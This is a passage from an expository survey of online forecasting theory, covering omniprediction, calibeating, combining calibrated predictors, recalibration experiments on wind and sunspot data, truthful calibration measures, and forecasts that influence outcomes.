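The change greatly reduces the amount of data needed. When the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, an earlier method based on calibration needed about $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ examples for an error of $\varepsilon$, whereas learning for one loss takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is ten billion examples versus one hundred, ignoring constants. The new method nearly matches the lower figure. In the sequential game, its regret to a class of $N$ rules is of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, up to a logarithmic factor, for all losses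 that change no faster than the action. The best possible regret for a single loss of this kind is also of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

### Two rules that no forecaster can match for everyone

U-calibration covers every bounded proper scoring rule, but *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) proves that an omnipredictor cannot, even with only two rivals. Suppose one rival forecasts $x$, the air pressure on a scale from 0 to 3/4, and the other forecasts $x+\frac14$. Then for every forecaster, some sequence and some proper rule with values between 0 and 1 make the expected regret at least $T/12$.

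The proof adapts the previous section's example of a rule with a jump, but a coin toss decides each day's weather. The pressure again moves towards a limit $L$ in ever smaller steps, and here it is above $L$ on every wet day and below $L$ on every dry day. A user with threshold $L$ who follows the forecast $x$ never makes a mistake, and neither does a user with threshold $L+\frac14$ who follows $x+\frac14$.

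One forecaster can't serve both users this well. If it forecasts $x$, it stays close to $L$, so the user with the higher threshold is unprepared on every wet day. If it forecasts $x+\frac14$, the user with the lower threshold takes unneeded precautions on every dry day. Any forecast in between causes mistakes for one user or the other every day.

The rivals here are continuous and simple, and the jump comes from the users' losses. The problem disappears if the rivals can forecast only whole percentages. Moving a threshold between two neighbouring percentages then doesn't change which of a rival's forecasts lie above it, so only about a hundred thresholds matter. In this case, Okoroafor and colleagues' method has regret of order $\sqrt T$ for all bounded proper rules, up to logarithmic factors.

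Another approach is to limit how much weight a loss can put on any one threshold. Liu and colleagues prove that a loss made up of V-shaped losses is mixable at rate $\beta$ exactly when its weight at each threshold $v$ is at most $1/(\beta v(1-v))$. The largest such rate is 1 for log loss and 2 for the Brier score, the same learning rates used earlier for averaging predictors. Their algorithm's regret against a class of $N$ rules is of order $T^{1/3}(\ln N)^{2/3}/\beta$, up to logarithmic factors, for all mixable proper losses at once.

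The exponent 1/3 is the best possible. An opponent can divide a million days into 100 phases of 10,000 days, each with its own chance of rain. One rival always forecasts slightly more than this chance, and the other slightly less. In each phase, the share of wet days typically differs from the chance of rain by about 0.005 through luck, which favours one of the rivals. After the last day, the opponent picks one rival and chooses a loss with extra weight on thresholds near the chances of rain in the phases where luck favoured that rival. Each phase adds a roughly constant amount to the regret, so the total is of order 100, the cube root of a million. With more phases, each would be shorter, so luck would have larger effects and the ranges of thresholds for different phases would start to overlap.

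The table shows how regret grows for different families of losses and rivals. The figures are for a million days and omit constants and logarithmic factors, except for $T/12$, which is an exact lower bound.

| Losses covered at once | Constant rivals | Finite class of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | $\ln T\approx14$ | doesn't grow |
| All proper losses with limited slope | $\ln T\approx14$ | $T^{1/3}=100$ |
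| All bounded proper losses | $\sqrt T=1{,}000$ | at least $T/12\approx83{,}333$ |

In the first row, constant rivals are harder to match because there are infinitely many of them. In the other rows, rules that use information are much harder to match. Liu and colleagues also combine several guarantees in one forecaster. Against a finite class of rules, its regret doesn't grow with time for the Brier score and log loss, grows like $T^{1/3}$ for all other mixable proper losses, and grows like $\sqrt T$ for losses with limited slope, whether or not they are proper.

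### A different rival for every forecast

Swap regret can be combined with competing rules by comparing the forecaster with a different rule for each forecast value. For example, one rule might have done better on days with a forecast of 0.1, and another on days with a forecast of 0.9. *Fast Rates for Swap-Agnostic Learning of Proper Losses* (Okoroafor, 2026) reduces this combined regret from order $T^{2/3}$ to $T^{1/3}$ for the Brier score and other proper losses with limited slope. Over a million days, it falls from 10,000 to 100, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

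Earlier methods treated the days with each forecast value as a separate learning problem, so a finer grid of forecasts meant more problems with less data each. Okoroafor uses a term that those methods ignored, which for the Brier score is the squared distance between forecasts from the previous section. Let $g_t=f_t-p_t$, where $f_t$ is the forecast of whichever rule the rival uses that day, so that the day's regret is $2g_t(y_t-p_t)-g_t^2$. Suppose the forecaster can guarantee, for every possible choice of rules, that

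$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t(y_t-p_t)\le\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t^2+a.$$

The squares then cancel, and the total regret is at most $2a$. A rival that is far from the forecasts may correlate strongly with the errors, but it also incurs a large penalty for the distance. Okoroafor calls guarantees of this form *second-order multicalibration*. The number $a$ still depends on how finely the forecaster rounds, but a finer grid increases it much less than before.

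A single forecaster can achieve the $T^{1/3}$ rate for all convex proper losses with slope at most 1. For all bounded proper losses, the rate is $\sqrt T$ if the competing predictors use finitely many forecast values.

### What the forecasts cost to compute

Farina and Perdomo split multicalibration into two tasks. A learning algorithm watches the past errors and produces a weighted combination of tests, $S(p)$, with more weight on the tests that correlate best with the errors. The forecaster then looks for a random forecast that satisfies

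$$\mathbb E\bigl[S(p)(y-p)\bigr]\le\varepsilon$$

both for rain and for dry weather. This is Vovk and Shafer's game against a sceptic, with the combined test as the sceptic's stake. The multicalibration error is then at most the regret of the learning algorithm, plus the small errors $\varepsilon$.

Finding the random forecast takes little computation. The time grows only like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and Liu and colleagues show that for yes-or-no events the forecaster needs to randomize over at most three values. Most of the computation is in the learning algorithm. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 losses, a method that keeps a weight for every rule-loss pair updates a million weights a day. For a larger class, the forecaster can use any existing algorithm that learns the class efficiently, including one that handles late outcomes.

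Farina and Perdomo's method also gives omniprediction for events with more than two outcomes. Liu and colleagues warn that the amount of data this requires often grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Their own result for all mixable losses covers only yes-or-no events, because it builds those losses from a set of simple ones, and nobody knows a similar set for events with more outcomes.

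## Improving on an existing forecaster's record

A mixture of Steady and Pattern can't correct Pattern's excessive caution, because it uses each predictor's forecasts as stated. The forecaster in *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) instead learns from the record how often the event has occurred after each of a predictor's forecasts. Each evening, it receives the predictor's forecast $f_t$ before stating its own. In the long run, its Brier score is lower than the predictor's by at least the part of the predictor's score that is due to poor calibration.

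### Two parts of the Brier score

Suppose a predictor announces 0.8 on 50 days, of which 30 are wet, and 0.2 on another 50, of which 5 are wet. The last three columns show averages per day:

| Announced | Days | Share wet | Brier score | Calibration | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| All | 100 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.025 | 0.165 |

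The split comes from the identity that showed the Brier score to be proper. If a share $q$ of the days with forecast $f$ are wet, the average squared error on those days is

$$(f-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The *calibration score* is the average of the first term over all days, and the *refinement score* is the average of the second. The calibration score squares each group's discrepancy, whereas the calibration error in earlier sections adds up the absolute values. In this example, the calibration error is 0.15 a day. If either the calibration score or the calibration error goes to zero, so does the other.

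The refinement score depends only on how the predictor sorts the days into groups. A predictor who states 0 before every wet day and 1 before every dry day has the worst possible Brier score, 1, but a perfect refinement score of 0. Foster and Hart regard refinement as the measure of expertise. In one of their examples, rain usually lasts exactly two days, so a second wet day follows the first with probability 0.9, and a dry day follows the second with probability 0.9. An expert who knows this can give each situation its own forecast. Each group then contributes only 0.09 to the refinement score, whatever numbers the expert uses for the two forecasts.

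A forecaster could remove the calibration error by ignoring the predictor and running one of the calibration algorithms, but it would lose the predictor's sorting. A better correction would replace each forecast with the observed frequency for its group. Changing 0.8 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.1 keeps the sorting and lowers the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.165. But nobody knows these frequencies until the end.

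### Using the frequency so far

Foster and Hart solve this by using the frequencies observed so far. When the predictor announces 0.8, the forecaster looks up the earlier days when the predictor announced 0.8 and states the share that were wet. If 13 of 20 such days were wet, it states 0.65. The first time the predictor announces a value, the forecaster can state any probability, such as 1/2.

Suppose the weather keeps repeating wet, wet, dry. The forecaster gives 1/2 the first time Pattern gives 0.9 and the first time Pattern gives 0.1. It replaces every later 0.9 with 1 and every later 0.1 with 0. Its total Brier score is 0.5 however long the cycle continues, while Pattern's total grows by 0.01 a day and is worse after day 50.

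To see why this works in general, take the days with one particular announced value. Suppose the $i$th outcome differs by $d$ from the average of the previous $i-1$. The forecaster stated that average, so its loss is $d^2$. The new outcome moves the average by $d/i$, and the sum of squared deviations from the average rises by

$$(i-1)\left(\frac di\right)^2+\left(d-\frac di\right)^2=\left(1-\frac1i\right)d^2.$$

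This sum is the group's total contribution to refinement. The forecaster therefore falls behind it by only $d^2/i$, which is at most $1/i$. Over $n$ days these amounts add up to at most $\ln n+1$. If the predictor uses $N$ different values over $T$ days, the forecaster's total Brier score exceeds the refinement total by at most

$$N\left(\ln\frac TN+1\right).$$

The bound holds even if an opponent chooses both the weather and the predictor's forecasts. The forecaster doesn't need to randomize, because the guarantee concerns its Brier score and doesn't require its own forecasts to be calibrated.

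The bound becomes a quarter as large if the forecaster instead runs a separate copy of the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator for each announced value. On the 100-day record, its Brier total is then at most 18.75, whatever the order of wet and dry days, compared with the predictor's 19. The plain version's bound is too loose to guarantee an improvement on so short a record. Foster and Hart prove that no method can improve on the leading term of the new bound, which is $\frac14\ln T$ for a single announced value. In their proof, an opponent draws a coin's bias at random and tosses that coin every day, so the forecaster incurs extra loss while it learns the bias.

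The same estimator also works for log loss. The plain version can incur infinite log loss, because it predicts 0 or 1 whenever a group's outcomes so far all agree, and the next outcome may differ. By the earlier bound for the estimator, the extra log loss is at most $\frac12\ln n+\ln2$ for a value that the predictor uses $n$ times.

The refinement score is also the lowest Brier score possible from translating each announced value into a fixed probability. Calibeating therefore means having low regret against all such translations. The announcements don't have to be numbers. A predictor could say "red sky" or "clear sky", and the forecaster would learn how often rain follows each phrase.

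The method needs repeated announcements, however. If every announcement is different, each group contains one day, and the refinement score is zero even for a predictor with no information. Over 10,000 days, the smaller bound is about 0.014 a day with whole percentages, but 0.083 with forecasts to three decimal places, which would exceed most improvements. Rounding the announcements first lowers the bound, but it may merge days that the predictor had good reason to separate.

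### Staying calibrated as well

The forecaster's own forecasts may be badly calibrated. A running frequency changes with almost every update, so many forecasts occur only once. Somebody else could then try to calibeat the new forecasts, and a third person could try to calibeat those, with errors accumulating each round.

Foster and Hart avoid this by running a separate copy of the randomized balancing algorithm, described in the section on calibration, for each value the predictor announces. When the predictor announces 0.8, the forecaster uses only the record of its own forecasts from earlier days when the predictor announced 0.8. This makes it calibrated within every group of days that share both an announcement and a forecast. Dividing groups more finely never raises the refinement score, so the forecaster's Brier score is at most the predictor's refinement score plus an error term.

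The extra guarantee requires much more data. With two announced values and forecasts in tenths, the bound on the daily error is 0.025 after 10,000 days, as large as the entire calibration score in the 100-day example. After a million days it is 0.003. Without the calibration requirement, the bound is already below 0.0005 after 10,000 days.

A deterministic forecaster can calibeat a predictor and satisfy a smoothed form of calibration at the same time. Foster and Hart's original proof of this result contained an error, which they corrected in March 2026.

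### Other scoring rules

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that every proper scoring rule splits into calibration and refinement in the same way. The predictor in the 100-day example has an average log loss of 0.570, of which 0.071 is calibration and 0.499 is refinement.

When a user best responds to the forecasts, the user's loss is itself a proper scoring rule, and the calibration score under that rule equals what the user could have saved per day by choosing a better response to each announced value. Suppose an unneeded precaution costs \$7 and being unprepared for rain costs \$3, so the user takes the precaution when the forecast is at least 0.7. On the 50 days with a forecast of 0.8, the user spends \$140 on unneeded precautions. Taking no precautions on those days would have cost \$90, so the calibration score totals \$50 over the 100 days. A forecaster that calibeats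 the predictor under this user's loss saves the user at least that much, apart from the error term.

Calibrated forecasts serve every user with a bounded loss, as the previous section showed, but calibeating under the Brier score doesn't carry over to other rules in this way. In Foster and Hart's counterexample, two forecasters predict the same ten days, five of them wet:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Days | Wet days |
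|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| Old | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| New | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| New | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| New | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The new one has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, so it calibeats the old one. But the umbrella seller from the previous section makes two mistakes with the old forecasts and three with the new ones. Foster and Hart show that the same thing can happen under a smooth scoring rule, although the difference there is only 0.1757 against 0.1754.

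The new forecaster has lost some of the old one's information. It never rained on the days when the old forecast was 0.2 and the new one was 0.5. A forecaster that is calibrated within each combination of old and new forecasts avoids this mistake. The randomized method with a separate copy for each announced value therefore calibeats the predictor under all bounded proper rules at once. The guarantee is weaker than for the Brier score, because the error for some rules can be as large as the square root of the Brier error. For a user who decides by a threshold, a Brier error of 0.0025 could mean an error of 0.05.

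The simpler method, stating the frequency so far, works for every rule whose loss has limited slope, and its average error still shrinks like $\ln T/T$. It can fail for the umbrella seller, whose loss jumps at 1/2. If the predictor always announces the same value, the method becomes the running average from the previous section, which misleads the seller every day on Dawid's sequence.

### Several predictors at once

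To calibeat several predictors, the forecaster can group days by the combination of their predictions. If one predictor gives 0.8 and another gives 0.3, the forecaster states the share of wet days among earlier days with the same pair. This grouping is at least as fine as each predictor's own, so the forecaster's long-run average Brier score is no worse than the lowest of their refinement scores. Its score can be much better, because the guarantee covers every way of turning the predictions into a probability, and weighted averages are only a small part of these.

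The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of predictors. Ten predictors who each forecast in tenths have about 26 billion combinations, and most would never occur twice. Foster and Hart therefore suggest calibeating each predictor separately and then combining the corrected forecasts. If we combine them with the aggregating algorithm, which weights predictors by past loss, this step adds at most $\frac12\ln10\approx1.15$ to the total loss for ten predictors. Over 10,000 days, the full bound on the excess over the best refinement score is about 0.0023 a day. However, this method can miss information that only the combination of the original forecasts contains.

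Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, give a simple example with two calibrated predictors. Here it is for 90 days:

| Days | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Share wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 31–60 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 61–90 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Neither predictor forecasts a zero chance of rain, but it never rains when both forecast 1/3. Each has an average Brier score of 0.222, and averaging their forecasts reduces it only to 0.204. Someone who knew how often it rains for each pair of forecasts would score 0.148. Calibeating the predictors separately doesn't help, since their calibration scores are already zero.

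### Combining calibrated predictors without seeing the weather

If we know that both predictors are calibrated, we can work out the last column without observing any weather. Predictor 2 forecasts 2/3 only on the first 30 days, so 20 of them must be wet. Predictor 1 forecasts 1/3 on the first 60 days, so those must also include exactly 20 wet days, which means days 31 to 60 are all dry. Predictor 1 forecasts 2/3 on the last 30 days, so the frequency there is 2/3.

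Calibration usually leaves several possible sets of frequencies. Guo and colleagues therefore look for the decision rule with the highest worst-case payoff across all frequencies consistent with both predictors being calibrated. Calibration restricts the frequencies only through linear inequalities, so a linear program can find the rule. The program grows with the number of combinations of predicted values, which makes it impractical when there are many predictors and each uses many values. If the predictors are perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed payoff is at least as good as the payoff from the best way of using any single predictor.

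It may be no better. In another of their examples, it rains half the time, and one predictor states 1/3 or 2/3 while the other states 1/6 or 3/4. We can picture a shopkeeper who earns \$3 by stocking umbrellas on a wet day, \$1 by stocking sunglasses on a dry one, and nothing after the wrong choice, so umbrellas are the better choice when the chance of rain is above 1/4. The predictors' information is independent given the weather, and a shopkeeper who knows this can earn an average of \$1.67 a day. Calibration alone guarantees only \$1.64, which the shopkeeper could also earn by using the second predictor alone.

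The difficulty comes from days when the forecasts are 2/3 and 1/6. The true chance of rain is then 2/7, just high enough to justify stocking umbrellas. But calibration is consistent with any value from 0 to 3/7, so a cautious shopkeeper can't rely on the chance being 2/7.

In a sequential version, the decision-maker never sees the weather and doesn't know in advance how often each combination of forecasts will occur. Guo and colleagues' method estimates these frequencies from past forecasts and solves a similar optimization problem each day. If the combinations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the predictors are perfectly calibrated, the regret over $T$ days, relative to the best guaranteed payoff, is of order $\sqrt T$. Any calibration error can add a term proportional to $T$.

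The assumption of a fixed distribution is necessary. Suppose both predictors are calibrated and forecast a 1/2 chance of rain on each of the first 30 of 90 days. For the next 30 days the first forecasts 1/2 and the second forecasts 0, and then they swap. The last 60 days must all be dry, because one of the predictors forecasts 0 on each of them. Each predictor forecasts 1/2 on 60 days in total, so it must rain on 30 of those, which can only be the first 30 days. If the predictors forecast 1 instead of 0, the first 30 days must all be dry. Nobody can tell during those 30 days which case applies, so if each correct decision earns one point, every method has an expected regret of at least 15 points in one of the two cases, or one sixth of the number of days.

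A decision-maker that sees the weather after each decision does not have this problem. It can learn the best action for each combination separately, as the forecaster does when it calibeats several predictors. With $m$ combinations and a fixed set of actions, its regret to the best rule is of order $\sqrt{mT}$. This method does not use the predictors' calibration, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether using it would allow faster learning.

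## What the guarantees mean in practice

Every guarantee so far holds even if an opponent picks the outcomes to make the forecasts look bad. Outcomes such as the weather aren't picked that way. Users have more reason to care about how good the forecasts are on ordinary data, and about what a guarantee leaves out even when it holds.

### Tests on real data

The tests on bookmakers' odds and the tests of the Defensive Booster used methods designed for low regret. There is less evidence for calibration methods. Vovk and colleagues report only that K29 performs well on a standard benchmark data set.

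In *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, Kuleshov and Ermon (2017) recalibrated existing classifiers by dividing each classifier's scores into ranges, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and running a separate randomized calibration algorithm on each range. Foster and Hart later used a similar construction to calibeat a predictor while staying calibrated.

In a simulation of fair coin tosses, the classifier gave 0.7 before every 1 and 0.3 before every 0. A calibration algorithm that ignored the classifier always forecast 0.5. The recalibrated forecasts became perfect, because each range of the classifier's forecasts contained only one kind of outcome. Both methods had low calibration error after about 300 tosses, so calibration error alone could not be used to distinguish them.

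Two tests used real data. The first recalibrated a question-answering system, using 641 training questions and 276 test questions. The system's original probabilities below 0.9 matched the observed frequencies poorly. Recalibration improved the match and left the squared error about the same. The second test predicted type 1 diabetes from the genes of 3,443 people, of whom 1,963 had the disease. The original scores were badly calibrated outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Recalibration made them almost perfectly calibrated, with a squared error within 0.01 of the original.

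Kuleshov and Ermon compared their method only with the original scores. The diabetes scores were a linear classifier's outputs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so they were not probabilities. A standard correction fitted to past data might have worked just as well.

There is also a proof that recalibration can preserve accuracy only when accuracy is measured with a proper scoring rule. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, and recalibration can increase it. Suppose the outcomes repeat 0, 0, 1 and the classifier always predicts 0. Its average absolute error is 1/3. A calibrated forecaster with no other information has to predict 1/3 every time, and its average absolute error is 4/9.

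*Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon, 2024) includes a standard correction, isotonic recalibration, in its experiments. This correction fits an increasing curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies. The experiments forecast quantities instead of yes-or-no events, so each forecast is a whole distribution. They cover hourly wind power in Texas in 2022 and the monthly number of sunspots, with 1,000 forecasts for each series. The paper's own method, ORCA, is a form of defensive forecasting that controls several errors at once, including the shortfall against the original forecaster's score.

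The table shows two errors for each method. The calibration error is the sum of the squared differences between each of the 99 levels from 1% to 99% and how often the outcome fell below the forecast's value for that level. The forecast error is the absolute error of the forecast's mean, divided by the average of that mean and the outcome.

| Series and forecaster | Calibration error: original | Isotonic | ORCA | Forecast error: original | Isotonic | ORCA |
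|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, gradient trees | 0.163 | 0.246 | 0.013 | 0.403 | 0.554 | 0.405 |
| Wind, neural network | 0.142 | 0.121 | 0.083 | 0.353 | 0.567 | 0.397 |
| Wind, Hoeffding tree | 0.212 | 0.186 | 0.016 | 0.545 | 0.428 | 0.431 |
| Wind, past distribution | 0.126 | 0.094 | 0.017 | 0.545 | 0.359 | 0.391 |
| Sunspots, gradient trees | 0.100 | 0.242 | 0.045 | 0.505 | 1.081 | 0.513 |
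| Sunspots, neural network | 0.048 | 0.147 | 0.042 | 0.447 | 1.061 | 0.453 |
| Sunspots, Hoeffding tree | 0.072 | 0.116 | 0.040 | 0.432 | 1.061 | 0.479 |
| Sunspots, past distribution | 0.046 | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.534 | 1.016 | 0.576 |

ORCA had the lowest calibration error in all eight cases. Isotonic recalibration made calibration worse in five of them and roughly doubled the forecast error on sunspots. But the original forecasts were already fairly well calibrated. An error of 0.163 corresponds to a typical gap of about four percentage points at each level, which ORCA reduced to about one. ORCA lowered the forecast error in two cases and raised it in six. Two of those increases exceeded 10% by the figures in the table, although Marx and colleagues count only one.

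The theorem doesn't cover ORCA itself. The guaranteed method has to solve an optimization problem before each forecast, and for some kinds of calibration no efficient way to solve it is known. ORCA searches for an approximate solution by gradient descent and uses the best one it finds. The results on two series are therefore evidence for a practical approximation.

In a second experiment, a wind-farm operator commits to an output for each of the next 24 hours and pays a penalty for any deviation, at different rates for surpluses and shortfalls. The operator paid consistently lower penalties when it based its decisions on the recalibrated forecasts rather than the original ones.

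### When no predictor in the class is good

Low regret is of little use if every predictor in the class is poor. If the best of 1,000 predictors has an average Brier score of 0.24 over 10,000 days, averaging all 1,000 forecasts guarantees a score below 0.2404, but a physical simulation outside the class might score 0.10.

Höltgen (2026) similarly complains in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration algorithms and defensive forecasting often just converge to base rates. We can divide the information into regions and correct the errors in each, but he thinks this is little better than forecasting each region's average, and someone has to choose the regions beforehand. He contrasts this with weather forecasters who learned to sort similar situations by how likely rain seemed, and then attached a calibrated number to each category. In a simulation with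 fine enough measurements, no input occurs twice, so its forecasts can't come from looking up how often it rained in identical conditions.

The kernel methods are less limited than this, because they also learn from days that are merely similar. But somebody still has to choose the kernel, which determines what counts as similar. Likewise, in the coin-tossing simulation, all the skill came from the classifier.

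### Coverage without looking at the data

A forecaster can achieve some guarantees without any information. Perdomo and Recht give an example with quantiles. Every evening, the forecaster states a temperature that the next day's maximum should stay at or below with probability 0.9. The test is *coverage*, the share of days on which the maximum stays at or below the stated temperature.

Suppose the maximum is always above −50°C and never above 60°C. The defensive method keeps a running total of the number of covered days minus 0.9 times the number of days. If the total is zero or less, the forecaster states 60°C, which is certain to cover the next day. Otherwise it states −50°C, which is certain not to. The forecaster therefore states 60°C on the first day and −50°C on the second, then repeats nine days of 60°C and one of −50°C forever. After 1,000 days, coverage is exactly 90%. For any target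 $q$, the error after $T$ days is at most

$$\frac{\max(q,\,1-q)}{T-1}.$$

This is a much faster rate than the usual $1/\sqrt T$, and the forecaster never needs to look at a thermometer.

The calibration error in Marx and colleagues' table has the same weakness. A forecaster of wind power could give probability $u$ to no output and $1-u$ to full capacity, changing $u$ each hour from 0.005 to 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. If the actual output always lies strictly between these extremes, the forecast probability of an output at or below the actual one is always $u$. Over each cycle of 100 hours, the outcomes match all 99 levels exactly, so the calibration error is zero. The columns for forecast error are therefore essential to the comparison.

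A stronger test checks coverage separately on chosen sets of days, and the sets may depend on the forecast. The alternating forecasts fail this test because coverage is 0% on the days with a forecast of −50°C and 100% on the others. Perdomo and Recht describe a method that passes such tests. Like Foster and Hart's balancing algorithm, it chooses at random between two neighbouring values whose past errors have opposite signs. The total error on each set is of order $\sqrt T$. Perdomo and Recht assume that the next day's temperature has a spread-out distribution. Otherwise an opponent could place the temperature between the two values and control whether the day counts as covered.

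### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

The quantile test is unusually weak, but Sandroni's theorem applies to every test of fixed length. If forecasters who know the true probabilities reliably pass such a test, an ignorant forecaster can pass it just as reliably by randomizing. A single pass is therefore no evidence of expertise if the forecaster could have prepared for the test.

The theorem applies only to tests that someone who knows the true probabilities is likely to pass. A test that passes anyone whose Brier score averages less than 0.1 over 1,000 days doesn't meet this requirement. If the events are fair coin tosses, an ignorant forecaster has no realistic chance of passing, but someone who knows that the coin is fair would state 1/2 every day, score 0.25 and fail too. The score depends on how predictable the events are as well as on how much the forecaster knows.

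Comparing two forecasters on the same events avoids this problem. In 2008, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true process, a simple comparison can identify which one with high probability, unless the other's forecasts are also close to the truth. The sequence probabilities from the first section show why. If the expert's forecasts are true, the probability the impostor gave the record, divided by the probability the expert gave it, has an expected value of at most 1. The impostor therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever leading by a factor of 100. If the impostor's forecasts are wrong by 0.1 every day, the impostor's expected total log loss after 1,000 days is at least 20 higher than the expert's, which corresponds to a ratio of about 500 million to one in the expert's favour.

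The rivals must forecast without seeing each other's forecasts. An impostor who sees the expert's forecasts first can copy them, or calibeat them if they are badly calibrated. Even if neither rival knows anything, one may still win the comparison.

Another defence is to limit the forecaster's computation. Sandroni's theorem shows that a strategy for passing the test exists, but finding it may take far too much computation. In 2009, Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra constructed a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can't always fool without solving computationally hard problems. Limiting computation therefore restores some power to testing, but their test is a special construction. Ordinary calibration is still just as easy to fake, because the balancing algorithm takes almost no time.

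### When honesty costs points

An expert who knows the true probabilities may have a reason to hide them. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, repeat an example with three periods of equal length, say 100 days each. In the first, each day has an independent 50% chance of rain. The second is always dry and the third always wet, and the forecaster knows all this.

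An honest forecaster states 1/2 for the first 100 days, 0 during the dry period and 1 during the wet period. If 56 of the first 100 days are wet, its calibration error is 6. A strategic forecaster keeps stating 1/2 for the first 12 days of the dry period before switching to 0. Its forecast of 1/2 then covers 112 days, of which 56 were wet, so its calibration error is zero. However, its Brier total is 28, which is worse than the honest forecaster's 25. If fewer than 50 of the first 100 days are wet, the strategic forecaster can correct the shortage in the same way by stating 1/2 on some days of the wet period.

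Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, found that all existing calibration measures are far from truthful. For each one, there are simple processes on which a strategic forecaster gets an error near zero while the honest forecaster's error grows like a power of the number of days. They propose a new measure based on smooth calibration error and random subsets of the days. Under this measure, no strategy can improve on honest forecasting by more than a constant factor.

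Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can be exactly truthful if, as the record grows, its error goes to zero for calibrated forecasts and stays clear of zero for miscalibrated ones. The argument is simplest for a measure that ignores the order of the days. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each of the first $n$ days is wet or dry, and the next $n$ days are certain to be wet. An honest forecaster states 1/2 for the first $n$ days and 1 for the rest. With probability $2^{-n}$, the first $n$ days are all dry, and the honest forecaster looks badly miscalibrated because none of the days given a forecast of 1/2 were wet. A forecaster who keeps stating 1/2 for all $2n$ days looks perfectly calibrated, because half of them were wet. For large enough $n$, the measure must give this second forecaster a lower error. A forecaster who is honest except in this one case therefore has a lower expected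 error than one who is always honest.

For measures that depend on order, the proof changes a typical calibrated record into a miscalibrated one, one day at a time. At least one of these changes must raise the expected error, and a strategic forecaster can gain on that day by avoiding the change. The gain from this argument is tiny because it depends on a history that almost never happens.

Near-truthfulness is possible. Gokul and colleagues take the average smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for luck, replace any negative result with zero and add a small multiple of the average Brier score. Honest forecasters then rarely pay for luck, and the Brier term rewards honesty every day. With an allowance and a weight of $T^{-1/4}$, no strategy can beat honesty by more than a factor of

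$$1+e^{-\sqrt T/64}$$

once $T$ is large enough. At a million days, the formula allows an advantage of about one part in six million. However, the allowance is then about 0.03, so the calibration part ignores any smaller error.

A proper scoring rule avoids these difficulties because forecasters maximize their expected score each day by reporting the probability they believe. Calibration error is safer for diagnosing a finished record than for deciding how to pay or rank forecasters.

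### When forecasts change the outcome

Regret compares the forecaster and its rivals on the same outcomes. This is reasonable for the weather, but a forecast of a bank run can cause one. If people had followed a rival's forecasts instead, they might have behaved differently, and we can't use the rival's loss on the actual record to infer what would have happened.

Vovk gives an example of how misleading the comparison can be, restated here with a café. Customers would come every evening if the café opened, but the owner believes nobody would. Staying closed costs \$1 an evening. The owner thinks opening would cost \$2 because the room would be empty, but it would actually cost nothing.

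The owner therefore stays closed, and no customers come. The forecast of no customers is right every evening, so it has a perfect Brier score and perfect calibration. Regret doesn't reveal the mistake either, because on the recorded outcomes a rival who opened every evening would have served nobody and lost \$2 each time. The owner appears to save \$1 an evening but actually loses \$1, and every evening adds support to the false belief.

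Vovk calls a decision-maker *small* if its decisions don't affect future outcomes and *big* if they do. Almost all the theory is about small ones. An example of a big one is a café owner who forecasts that no customers would come in the evening, and so closes before then. A sceptic who bets imaginary money against these forecasts can't win, because no customers come to a closed café. Testing the owner's belief requires opening for an evening, which is a mistake according to the owner's own theory. Vovk thinks decisions that affect outcomes are worth studying, but doesn't expect elegant theorems about them for some time.

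Smooth calibration still holds when forecasts influence outcomes, as we saw with defensive forecasting. Marx and colleagues therefore say that their guarantee covers feedback loops, such as those in finance and predictive policing. Their guarantee of a score close to the best original forecaster's also holds, but the scores are compared only on the outcomes that followed the published forecasts.

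### More than one step ahead

Most of the theorems concern only the next outcome, but many decisions depend on later ones. For a loss that depends on the next two outcomes, Vovk suggests running one copy of the algorithm on odd-numbered days and another on even-numbered days, so that each copy has the results of its last forecast before it makes another.

The same approach works for forecasts $k$ days ahead, using $k$ copies of the forecaster. Each copy learns from only one day in $k$, so a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ becomes $\sqrt k$ times as large, or about 2.6 times for forecasts a week ahead. For daily forecasts a year ahead, ten years of data would give each of the 365 copies only ten outcomes.

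The copies also learn nothing from each other. The forecasts for Friday made on Monday and Tuesday may come from copies with different records, and nothing makes the two forecasts consistent. Vovk says that cleaner and more principled approaches are needed.

### Bookkeeping or prediction

Vovk distinguishes predictions that are decisions, which we judge by their losses, from predictions that are statements about the world, which we can test and reject. Defensive forecasts look like statements about the world, but the forecaster chooses them so that a given set of tests can't reject them.

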